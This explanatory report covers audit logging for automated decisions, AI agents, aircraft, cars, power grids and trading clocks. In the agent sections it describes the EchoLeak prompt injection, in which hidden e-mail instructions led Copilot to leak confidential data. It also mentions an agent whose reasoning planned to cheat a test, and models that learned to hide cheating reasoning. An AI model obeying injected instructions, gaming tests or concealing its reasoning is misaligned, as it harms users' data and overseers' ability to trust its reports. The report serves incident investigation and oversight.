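Making outputs repeatable slows the model. When Thinking Machines Lab tested a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with its first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34 per cent for a later version in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, while *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74 per cent of throughput. Repeatability can also slow other customers' requests. Gond and colleagues found that if one request in a batch of 11 needed a repeatable answer, output for the whole batch fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Their alternative generates text at normal speed, recomputes it in fixed-size blocks, and goes back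 to the last matching token if the two versions differ. It recomputes only the requests that need repeatable answers, and auditing is one of its intended uses.

Exact replay now slows a model down less than it used to. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that many fast routines already give consistent results and that it is enough to fix the few values that depend on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes. They tested it on two models, but a slowdown of 4 to 17 per cent seems acceptable for a bank that runs its own model and may have to defend its refusals. A bank that buys answers from a provider can have exact replay only if the provider offers it.

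When a decision cannot be replayed exactly, the saved output is the evidence of what happened, and repeated runs can show only how likely that output was. A few matching runs are weak evidence that a system is consistent. Khatchadourian gives the example of a model that returns one label 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. Three runs of that model will all agree 73 per cent of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), and eight runs only 43 per cent.

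### Agents that use tools

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with other software. The model requests a tool, such as a web search or a payment system, and the software runs it and returns the result for the model to use in the next step. The agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. By the time it sends an e-mail or a payment, it may have read dozens of documents that the principal never saw.

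In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) noted that outsiders could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had failed to separate the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the e-mail as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's written reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

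Ezell and colleagues' general proposal covers activity logs, system documents and information about tools. The logs should hold the inputs and outputs of each component, including filters and any second model that checks the first. The tool information should include the tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart before, during and after the agent used it. Because prompts often contain personal information, they would put the exact system version and non-sensitive settings in every incident report, and have developers keep the full logs for investigators who ask.

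The log should record what each tool call requested and what it returned. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. For example, if a company lets its agent e-mail customers only after a member of staff approves, nobody can establish a violation from a log with no approval field. The log should also link each result to the later steps that used it, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends, so that an investigator can trace a leaked address back to the file it came from.

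Agents can also pass work to one another, in which case the last agent's log may point to the wrong party. For a case where agent A asks agent B to delete a file, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a log entry that identifies both agents, the task that led to the request, the permissions B used and the outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the trail coherent across agents and organisations. It also asks developers to log the plans an agent considered and rejected.

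Recording only the final decision would miss differences in how a system reached it. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, a model handled 50 data problems three times each. It made the same decision in all three runs on 84 per cent of the problems, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26 per cent. For a trade with a negative price, it chose "quarantine" in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human in only one, a difference that the decisions alone would not show.

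Keeping detailed records takes little computing time. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against rules and writes a signed entry with the arguments and the result. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds. It records which agent made the call but not the full chain of agents behind it, so it would only partly solve the problem of the deleted file.

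*Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compares several existing formats for agent records and finds that none keeps the structured content needed to replay an agent's requests word for word. Its own format builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software logs, and stores the complete messages, tool definitions and settings of each model call. The accompanying release contains 10,056 sessions with 241,674 model calls. These records were made to test the performance of computer systems, but an investigator would want the same content.

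A full list of an agent's actions may not be enough to repeat them. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the settings that the original runs had declared, 42 reruns matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of the additional matches had previously differed only in printed text, such as the expiry of a login credential, but four had ended with different data in the database despite receiving the same test result. The record should therefore include the state of the random-number generator.

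*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) avoids some of these problems by feeding the recorded answers of the model and tools back to the agent's code, so an engineer can run one part live with new code and keep the rest as it was. In one test incident, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, because the tool treated the sum of money as a number of shares. The replay showed that a cap would have blocked the sale. Recording took 23 microseconds per step. The tests gave the expected results on all six incidents, but Chawla and Koul built the incidents themselves and used a simulated model, so the tests show that the mechanism works but not how well it would work with a real agent that loops and retries.

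A complete log also does not show which step went wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents and had experts mark the mistakes. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent.

### A model's written reasoning

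Many language models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The model produces this text, but a different process may have produced its action. An investigator will probably still read the text first, because it looks like an explanation of why the system acted, and it can be valuable. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) observes that intent often appears there before any outward action, and Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning contained a plan to cheat on a test by skipping parts of it.

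Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation ought to mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran this test on several model families. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged the hints in 93.0 per cent of its reasoning texts and in 0.0 per cent of its final answers, so a firm that stored only the answers would have had no trace of the hint. These two figures come from keyword matching and are approximate. Across all models, one grading method rated 69.7 per cent of the reasoning faithful and another 82.6 per cent, so the estimate depends on the grading method.

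*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A mention may also prove little, since the model may bring up the hint only while checking an answer it reached another way. If this is right, the test overstates the failure rates, but an investigator still cannot tell from a particular reasoning text alone whether it is accurate.

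Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, explain that an agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping because two runs can contain identical tool calls for different reasons. For instance, one agent may have been checking every component in turn, while the other had spotted an error code. In their format, the agent records its intention and conclusions at each step, and separate programs log its tool calls, commands and file changes where it cannot alter them. Comparing the two records would expose an agent that listed a search in Montreal when the actual request was for Ashburn, but not one that gave a false reason for a search it did make. Tests of the format on a wider range of work are still under way.

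Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less informative by acting on it. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models during training for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. An investigator does best to treat written reasoning as a lead. If the text refers to an instruction hidden in an e-mail, the investigator can find the e-mail in the log, delete the instruction and run the agent again several times. If the leaks stop, the runs are much better evidence of the cause than the text.

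### Questions for the record

The first six rows below apply to any automated decision. The next three concern learned models, and the rest concern agents.

| Investigator's question | Field that answers it |
|---|---|
| What information did the system have? | Inputs as received, before any correction, with arrival times |
| Which rules were in force? | Code version on each machine, settings, and the history of installations |
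| What did it decide? | The output itself, with a mark on any default that other software filled in |
| What happened as a result? | Replies from the venue or other system, including partial results |
| Why did nothing happen? | Refusals with reasons, and regular entries showing that the system was running |
| Did a person step in? | Name, time and action |
| Why did this case fall on one side of the line? | Prepared inputs, score and threshold on that date |
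| Which model produced the score? | Exact version, plus the saved state if the model was still learning |
| Can anyone repeat the result? | Random numbers, settings as sent, chip type and number, numerical precision and batch handling |
| What had the agent read? | Full prompts and retrieved documents |
| What did the agent do? | Each tool call with its arguments, result and later uses |
| Was it allowed to? | Permissions at the time, and any approvals |
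| For whom was it acting? | Identity of the agent and its principal, parent task, and messages between agents |
| What reason did it give? | Written reasoning, stored beside independently captured tool calls |

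## How aircraft, cars and power grids record failures

A bank can store every loan application it handles, but a flight recorder has to fit its data into a small armoured case, and a car's crash recorder may have to finish writing after the collision has cut its power. Engineers must therefore choose which data these devices keep. Lawmakers must decide who may read the recordings, because the people recorded are often the ones an inquiry might blame.

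Most of these devices record continuously in a loop, replacing the oldest data with the newest once the memory is full. A loop is useful only if it is longer than the time between the cause of a failure and the moment something stops or copies the recording. Regulators have repeatedly found, after an accident or a near miss, that a loop was too short.

### What an airliner records

US airliners carry two crash-protected recorders. One of them, the flight data recorder, stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, heading, engine thrust and the positions of the flight controls. For airliners built since August 2002, US rules require at least 88 measurements and set how often each is recorded, based on how fast it can change. Vertical acceleration, for example, is recorded eight times a second and airspeed once a second. The recorder must hold at least 25 hours of data.

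The cockpit voice recorder captures sound, usually through a microphone on the overhead panel between the two pilots. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), investigators can estimate engine speed from the noise and hear stall warnings or the landing gear moving. They can also hear the pilots talking to each other, the cabin crew and air traffic control. These conversations are often the only evidence of what the pilots knew and intended.

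Each flight recorder's memory has to survive a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. Under international standards, airlines should also read out the recorders, normally once a year. Someone replays a complete flight, with the data converted into feet, knots and degrees, and checks that every measurement looks plausible. Without that check, a recorder could go years without recording altitude, and the airline might discover the fault only during an accident investigation.

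Many airlines add a third device, the quick access recorder, to monitor everyday flying. No US rule requires it, and it has no crash protection.

### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an exit, blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 as the aircraft climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries and the crew landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that four bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) describes how the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch during earlier flights until it came free.

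The flight data recorder contained about 68 hours of data, far more than the required 25. The quick access recorder covered only nine of the aircraft's 154 flights, but it stored more measurements of the cabin pressure system, so investigators relied on it for data on that system. Boeing's engineers also used its acceleration readings to study how the plug could have moved. They estimated that the 63-pound plug had at one moment pressed down with a force of only about 25 pounds.

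A third set of records came from the two cabin pressure controllers, which had their own memories. The pressure system's warning light had come on during four earlier flights, two of them on the two days before the accident. The controllers had stored the same fault code for all four events, and the manufacturer traced it to an intermittent failure of one microchip. On the two flights with detailed data, the backup controller had taken over and the pressure had stayed normal. The NTSB found no evidence connecting the warnings with the movement of the plug.

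None of these devices could show who had removed the bolts. Boeing's staff had opened the door plug at the factory so that others could repair some rivets. Company procedure required a removal record, but nobody created one, and no one investigators interviewed said they knew who had opened the plug. Knight Capital had a similar gap, since nobody checked which of its servers held the new code.

The voice recorder was no help either, because it held only two hours of sound and the surviving audio began at 6:31 p.m., about an hour and 20 minutes after the panel came off. Alaska's manual told crews to pull the recorder's circuit breaker, if possible, once the aircraft was secure, but nobody did so until maintenance staff arrived. Given the two-hour limit, they must have stopped the recorder at around 8:30. Pulling the breaker within an hour and a half of landing would have saved the sound of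 the blowout.

That sound would have helped explain why the captain and a flight attendant could not speak over the interphone, despite several attempts. The pilots had made a mistake with their headsets after taking off their oxygen masks, but the NTSB could not tell whether anything besides noise had caused the trouble while the masks were on. It therefore could not recommend a fix, which might have involved equipment, procedures or training.

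### From two hours of sound to 25

A severe crash cuts power to the cockpit voice recorder, which preserves the last two hours of sound. After a near miss, the aircraft lands normally and the recorder keeps running, overwriting the older sound. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to about 100 feet and flew over two aircraft waiting on the ground before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the sound of the approach.

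In October 2018 the NTSB asked the FAA to require cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound. The NTSB listed 22 investigations from then until early 2025 in which relevant cockpit sound was lost, including the investigation of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282. Ten of the 22 involved runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. These are among the events investigators most want to understand, because a runway collision could kill hundreds of people.

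Cost explains little of the US delay in requiring 25-hour voice recorders on new aircraft. When the US first required voice recorders, in the 1960s, they held 30 minutes. The FAA estimated that, with modern memory chips, a 25-hour unit would cost between almost nothing and $5,209 more than a two-hour one. International standards and EU rules already required 25 hours on large aircraft built after 1 January 2021.

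Replacing recorders on existing aircraft costs more, and estimates of how many aircraft would be affected varied. The FAA counted 23,273 aircraft at $25,000 each, or about $582 million. The NTSB counted 13,500, or about $338 million at the same price, and the manufacturer L3Harris counted 8,243. Congress settled the matter for airliners in May 2024, before the FAA finished its rule.

The resulting dates vary by aircraft. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice to operators from August 2026, sets them out:

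| Aircraft | 25-hour recorder required |
|---|---|
| Airliners, and other large transports with 30 or more seats, built on or after 16 May 2025 | Already in force |
| Heavier aircraft with 29 or fewer seats, outside airline service | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Lighter aircraft outside airline service that must carry a voice recorder | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners and large transports | By 16 May 2030 |

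The aircraft in the Alaska accident falls in the last row, so until 2030 the recording of a similar event on a similar aircraft could also be lost. Pulling the breaker promptly will still matter with a 25-hour loop, because a jet powered for 15 hours a day fills it in under two days, and in three of the NTSB's 22 cases investigators noted that somebody had reported the event late. The NTSB first asked for a firm procedure in 2002, and the FAA responded the next year with a notice advising operators to adopt one. After the 2024 accident, Alaska made its dispatchers and maintenance controllers, as well as its pilots, responsible for saving the recording.

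### Who may listen to the pilots

Pilots' unions opposed the longer recording. It would capture their members' whole day's work, including flights on which nothing went wrong. The FAA received 37 comments about privacy. Some warned of discipline, prosecution or leaks, and others, including the Teamsters union, argued that pilots who feared misinterpretation would speak less freely. The second objection also concerns safety, because airlines train pilots to question each other aloud.

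After a US aircraft accident, the NTSB, which has no power to punish anyone, usually takes the cockpit voice recorder. US law bars it from releasing the sound to the public, so it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. The FAA, which can fine a pilot or revoke a licence, may obtain the contents for an investigation but may not use them to do either. These limits give pilots a reason to tolerate the microphone, and investigators get evidence that would otherwise be harder to get.

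Protection is weaker against employers and prosecutors. Once the investigators return a recorder, the airline that owns it can use the contents, and the FAA says that use is outside its jurisdiction. The Independent Pilots Association complained that some countries use recordings in criminal cases, contrary to the international standard that the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents. The FAA replied that it had no reports of misuse by its own staff, which does not address the complaint. It went ahead because it judged the safety benefit greater.

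### A crash recorder in a car

A car's event data recorder, usually part of the unit that fires the airbags, holds the last few seconds of speed, braking and throttle position in temporary memory. If the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or if an airbag or similar one-use restraint fires, the recorder automatically copies that data into permanent memory so that newer data doesn't overwrite it.

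In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required event data recorders in cars to save five seconds of data at two readings a second, or about ten readings of each quantity. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 readings of each quantity.

Taking ten readings a second instead of two captures shorter actions. If a driver stamps on the accelerator instead of the brake for 0.3 seconds, the mistake may not appear in the record at two readings a second, but it would appear in about three readings at the higher rate. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres between readings at the lower rate and 1.4 metres at the higher rate.

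The longer window matters at intersections, where the cause may be a red light that the driver ignored well before the impact. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a later rule on the timetable, reports that five seconds captured less than 1 per cent of "total intersection event time", while 20 seconds captures up to 95 per cent of the stages of crossing an intersection. The first figure is hard to take literally, since it would mean that an intersection event lasts more than eight minutes. It may instead be the share of crashes that five seconds covered in full.

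NHTSA first set a deadline of 1 September 2027 for the longer recordings. Manufacturers objected that these need more permanent memory and larger capacitors, which store enough charge to finish writing the data if the crash cuts the power. Under the 2026 rule, a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars must comply from 1 September 2028, half from 2029, three-quarters from 2030 and all from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

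Manufacturers succeeded in delaying the upgrade even though it costs only $0.87 to $2.20 a car, by NHTSA's estimate. Their leverage came from the rule, which sets standards for recorders but does not require a car to have one. A trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, warned that some makers might switch the recorders off until they could redesign them. Over 99 per cent of new vehicles have a recorder, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that opposed the delay. NHTSA evidently preferred ten readings per crash for a few more years to the risk of having none. It also could not estimate how many lives the better data would save, which made an expensive deadline harder to defend.

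A fixed trigger can also miss a fatal collision. If a car weighing 1,800 kg hits a pedestrian weighing 80 kg at 40 km/h, it slows by only about 1.7 km/h (80 × 40 ÷ 1,880), even if it carries the pedestrian along. That is far below the 8 km/h change that triggers recording. Unless the driver also brakes hard enough or an airbag fires, the recorder may save nothing.

Access to recorded data follows a different principle in cars than in aviation. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. Others may read them only under listed exceptions, such as a court's authorisation or safety research that does not disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle identification number. A group from the engineering body IEEE warned NHTSA that outsiders could still use the diagnostic port to copy or delete a recording, and proposed locking the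 port with encrypted keys. NHTSA declined to add this to the 2026 rule because it was outside the scope of the rule as proposed.

### Automated driving needs a different record

Suppose a car with an automated driving system hits a stationary lorry, and the event data recorder shows a steady 50 km/h until 0.4 seconds before the impact, then braking. These speed and brake readings fit four explanations. The sensors may have failed to detect the lorry, the software may have mistaken it for a sign above the road, the brakes may have responded late to a timely command from the software, or a person may have been driving.

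SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineers' association, points out that with no human driver the system "could be the only witness" of a collision. The UN addresses this with a separate device, the data storage system for automated driving. UN News (2026) reported that in June 2026 countries adopted global rules for driverless vehicles requiring the device.

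The new device keeps two kinds of record, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks the UN's drafting documents. One is a list of time-stamped events, including when the automated system took control or gave it up, when the car left the conditions the system can handle, and how the system responded to a problem. The other is a detailed series of readings of the car's movements and information from its sensors in the moments around a trigger such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a late correction in April that made visual images compulsory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it.

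In the lorry example, the list of events would show whether a person or the system was driving, and the images would show whether the lorry was visible. The images alone would not show how the software classified the lorry, or whether it evaluated braking earlier and rejected that option. For that, an investigator would need the software's intermediate results, which a developer might keep for testing.

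GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that data stored in the car or on a remote server must be retrievable through an interface built to a public standard. That would let an investigator read the data without the manufacturer's private tools. The driver could see on the car's display when the automated driving system had been on, but access to exact times would be limited to protect privacy.

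The drafting group has yet to decide how to handle near misses. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from a British transport research company, includes them among the events that the data should help explain. But according to the notes of the group's March 2026 meeting, also listed on GlobalAutoRegs, the concept still needed clarifying. A near miss lacks the jolt of a collision, so its definition has to use something else that software can recognise, such as a distance or a rate of braking. A looser definition means more data, and suppliers already object to the volume. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European car suppliers' association, warns that keeping non-essential data would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design.

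The United States took part in the drafting but has not added the requirement to its own rules. In May 2026 NHTSA wrote that it would keep treating crash recorders and automated-driving storage as separate systems, and that a US vote for a global regulation would require it to start a new rulemaking.

### Three instruments on a power grid

Grid operators have to explain events spread over thousands of kilometres, in which automatic switches disconnect lines and power stations within a fraction of a second. They use several instruments together because no single one records both the detail and the whole course of a disturbance.

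| Instrument | What it stores | When it records |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-of-events recorder | The time at which each switch opened or closed | At every change |
| Fault recorder | The shape of the voltage and current waves, at about a thousand or more samples a second | When a trigger fires, such as a sudden drop in voltage |
| Phasor measurement unit | The size and timing of the waves, 10 to 60 times a second | Continuously |

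The third instrument depends on accurate clocks. In Europe the voltage rises and falls 50 times a second, so one full cycle of 360 degrees takes 20 milliseconds. Engineers work out how power is flowing between two places by measuring how far the wave at one runs ahead of the wave at the other. If one unit's clock is wrong by a millisecond, its reading is off by 18 degrees, enough to suggest a large flow that does not exist. The units therefore take their time from satellites. Electric Energy Online compares them to an MRI scan, and the older control-room system, which polls its instruments every few seconds, to an X-ray.

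Polling every few seconds also misses slow swings in voltage and power. If a swing takes five seconds to go up and down and the control room takes a reading every four, the readings look like scattered ups and downs. A phasor measurement unit that takes 50 readings a second records 250 during the same swing.

### Two blackouts, 22 years apart

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The US and Canadian governments set up a joint task force six days later. It published its final report, with 46 recommendations, on 5 April 2004, just under eight months after the blackout, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later*.

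Investigators of the August 2003 blackout in the U.S. and Canada had a great deal of data, but companies had recorded times in different ways, and not all their clocks followed the national time standard. Checking when each event had happened took a lot of work. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that wider use of synchronised recorders would have made the work much faster, and recommended requiring them. SEC staff had the same problem with the exchanges' clocks in 2010, but they could work minute by minute. The grid investigators needed more precise times because much of the final collapse took place within seconds.

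In North America, the PRC-002 standard from NERC, the industry's reliability body, requires all three kinds of recording at selected points on the grid. Clocks must stay within 2 milliseconds of universal time, and fault recorders must take at least 16 samples per cycle, or 960 a second. Owners must keep the data retrievable for ten days and hand them over within 30 days of a request. NERC has since written a similar standard for solar, wind and battery plants.

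The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off all of mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the work of a panel of 45 experts from operators and regulators. Its *28 April Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), released on 3 October, announced an account of the sequence of events. In the final report, published on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout, ENTSO-E (2026) attributed it to rapid voltage rises and power stations disconnecting one after another.

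The panel investigating the Iberian blackout could not establish why some of the first stations to disconnect had done so. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that fault recordings were missing or did not exist. The plants' owners all cited a lack of such data. Portugal and France had promptly supplied the data the panel requested, but collecting it from third parties in Spain "proved more challenging", according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reported that several Spanish distribution companies and generators had still not supplied everything when the first report appeared.

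The trade publication Digital Substation reported that phasor units were also too sparse to fully reconstruct the swings in the minutes before the collapse. So although the second inquiry had better instruments available, it took about three months longer than the first and left a larger gap at the start of its causal chain. The comparison is rough, because ENTSO-E describes the 2025 event as the first of its kind and the experts had to work out an unfamiliar mechanism. Still, missing recordings limited the reconstruction even though the clocks were synchronised.

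The missing recordings make it harder to establish who was responsible. A power station's owner may be partly at fault if the station disconnected while the voltage was still within the range it had to tolerate, but if the voltage had already gone beyond that range, the equipment did its job. The recordings, which the owners should have held, could have shown which happened. ECO News attributed the gap to a lack of cooperation, though the panel's words also fit plants that had no working recorder. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, which is a good reason to check recorders before anything goes wrong, as airlines do.

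The panel recommended better monitoring and closer exchange of data. Unlike the NERC standard, its recommendations do not bind plant owners, so European regulators would have to make them mandatory and set a deadline for handing over records.

### What carries over to software decisions

Some of this design depends on physics. Altitude means the same thing on every aircraft, and aircraft obey known laws, so investigators can calculate much that nobody recorded. Boeing's engineers, for example, calculated the load on a door plug from an unrelated sensor. Investigators cannot do the same with a learned model that scores loans. If the bank stored only nine of an applicant's ten answers, they cannot use physical laws to calculate the tenth, which may have decided the outcome.

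A short standard list can cover the circumstances of a decision, such as the time, the software version, the organisation running the software and whether a person had taken over. These mean roughly the same thing for a trading program, a car and an AI agent. The list of events in the UN's storage system for automated cars works this way, with richer data around a collision. A standard list of inputs is much harder to write, because a loan model and an agent that reads e-mail have almost no inputs in common.

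Having independent investigators read the records would be at least as valuable for software as for aircraft. The NTSB can take a flight recorder to its own laboratory and read it there, but software logs usually stay on the servers of the firm under examination, much as the fault recordings stayed with the Spanish plants. A regulator could move closer to the aviation model by requiring firms to deliver logs in a common format by a deadline, and by occasionally testing whether they can.

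The promise not to punish is harder to copy. It suits an inquiry into why an AI agent leaked a file, because the aim there is mostly to prevent another leak. It would make little sense for the SEC, which wants order records partly to catch manipulators. A law could give one body the full records for safety work and make the enforcement agency gather its own evidence, but both would then have to investigate the same event.

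The fixed trigger is the feature least suited to automated decisions such as lending. Sensors can detect a crash within milliseconds, but a wrongly refused loan looks exactly like a correctly refused one, and the applicant may complain months later. A recording loop must be longer than the time it takes to discover a failure, so a bank has to keep every decision for at least that long. At 20 kilobytes a decision and 10,000 decisions a day, a year's records take up 73 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

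Triggers are still necessary when there is too much raw data to keep, as with the cameras on an automated car. But triggers capture only the kinds of failure that somebody expected. A designer could guard against this by also saving a random sample of driving that set off no trigger, which would sometimes include a car that failed to notice a pedestrian and avoided hitting them only by luck.

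## Putting events from different machines in the right order

A car's crash recorder timestamps all its readings with one clock, so investigators don't have to reconcile different clocks to tell whether the driver braked before or after steering. An order to sell shares leaves records at a broker and perhaps several exchanges, each with its own clock. Mismatched clocks slowed the inquiry into the 2003 blackout and were one reason SEC staff studied the flash crash minute by minute. Better clocks help, and messages between machines can establish the order of some events without any clock, because a message must be sent before it is received.

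### Drift and correction

A computer keeps time by counting the vibrations of a small quartz crystal. No crystal vibrates at exactly its intended rate, and the rate changes with temperature and age. A crystal that runs fast by 10 parts in a million, an ordinary error for a cheap one, gains 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) every 10 seconds, 50 milliseconds in about 83 minutes and nearly a second in a day. The computer therefore has to keep comparing its clock with a better one.

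Many computers correct their clocks over a network, using the Network Time Protocol (NTP). A time server's answer is already out of date when it arrives, so the computer has to allow for the delay. Suppose the computer's clock is 8 milliseconds slow and messages take 4 milliseconds each way. The computer sends a request when its clock reads 0. The server's clock reads 12 when the request arrives and 13 when the reply leaves, and the computer's clock reads 9 when the reply arrives. The outward trip seems to have taken 12 milliseconds and the return trip −4 milliseconds. The clock's error is half the difference between them, (12 + 4) ÷ 2 = 8 milliseconds.

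This works only if both trips take equally long. If the request takes 6 milliseconds and the reply 2, the same calculation gives 10 instead of 8. The computer can't detect the mistake, because it can measure only the total travel time, which is still 8 milliseconds.

The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) uses a similar exchange but removes most of the unpredictable delay. Network cards stamp the messages as they leave and arrive, so a busy program cannot delay the stamp, and suitable switches report how long they held each message. On a well-built local network, PTP can keep clocks within a microsecond of one another. GPS satellites carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time, so a receiver with a rooftop antenna can work out the time to well within a microsecond without relying on a network. A trading firm can use such a receiver as its master clock and pass the time to its other machines by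 PTP.

### Maximum divergence

Market rules usually set a maximum divergence, which is the furthest a clock may stray from a reference. In the US the reference is the time kept by NIST. CAT NMS's *Assessment of the Business Clock Synchronization Requirements of the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2017), written for the exchanges and FINRA, sets out the limits in the CAT plan. Exchanges' clocks must stay within 100 microseconds of the reference and brokers' clocks within 50 milliseconds. Clocks used only for manual events, such as an order taken by telephone, may be off by up to a second.

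FINRA's Rule 6820, filed with the SEC in 2017, sets a 50-millisecond limit on a clock's total error, which combines the difference from the atomic clock, the delay in receiving the time and the drift since the last correction. The rule requires brokers to synchronise their clocks before the market opens and check them again during the day.

A clock can record time to the microsecond and still be 40 milliseconds wrong. In a notice published by the SEC (2020), FINRA proposed that firms report trade times to the same precision as the times they send to the CAT. That makes it easier to match the two reports of one trade, but it does not make any clock more accurate.

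### The gap that timestamps cannot settle

Suppose one broker stamps a cancellation at 10:00:00.000 and another stamps a sale 80 milliseconds later. If each clock may be off by up to 50 milliseconds in either direction, the cancellation could have happened as late as 10:00:00.050 and the sale as early as 10:00:00.030, so the sale may have come first. If the stamps were 120 milliseconds apart, the sale could not have happened before 10:00:00.070, so the cancellation must have come first.

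If two clocks are each within *d* of true time, timestamps less than 2*d* apart cannot show which event came first. If the clocks have different error limits, the threshold is the sum of those limits, which is 50.1 milliseconds for a US broker and an exchange.

The EU sets its limits on clock error by type of activity. Its original technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/574, allowed 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading, one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for voice trading and other negotiated trades. Trading venues had to stay within 100 microseconds or one millisecond, depending on how fast their systems were. Delegated Regulation 2025/1155 replaced that standard in 2025, keeping the range from 100 microseconds to one second and extending the duty to synchronize clocks to other firms that publish trade data, including the providers of the EU's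 new consolidated feeds of market data.

The trading program from the start of this report sends 300 orders a second, and the last column below shows how many it could send within each gap.

| Two clocks of this kind | Limit for each | Gap that timestamps cannot settle | Orders sent in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exchanges, or EU high-frequency traders | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds | Fewer than 1 |
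| Most other EU electronic traders | 1 millisecond | 2 milliseconds | Fewer than 1 |
| US brokers' electronic systems | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | 30 |
| Manual trading, US or EU | 1 second | 2 seconds | 600 |

An investigator comparing the program's orders with a cancellation at another broker has to allow for the 30 orders stamped before it and the 30 stamped after it, twice the number in the third row. Many firms trade at a similar pace. In the survey behind the assessment, about 12 per cent of respondents said they reported 100 million or more order events a month. Over 21 trading days, that averages at least 20 events every 100 milliseconds, and the rate must be far higher at the busiest moments.

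An investigator can sometimes show that clock errors were smaller than the maximum FINRA's rule allows. The rule requires brokers to keep a log of each synchronisation and its result for five years. If both brokers' logs show errors below 5 milliseconds around the time in question, the largest possible difference between their clocks falls from 100 milliseconds to 10.

It can also be larger than the rule implies, because clocks sometimes exceed their tolerances. About 46 per cent of the firms that answered the survey's question did not know how often this happened, and some large brokers said it happened several times a day.

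### Sequence without clocks

A machine that handles events one at a time can number them. An exchange's matching program does this, so its records show which of two traders' orders it handled first, even if the exchange's clock is badly wrong. But the numbers don't show whether an event came before or after one elsewhere, and an exchange that spreads its stocks over several machines may have a separate series on each.

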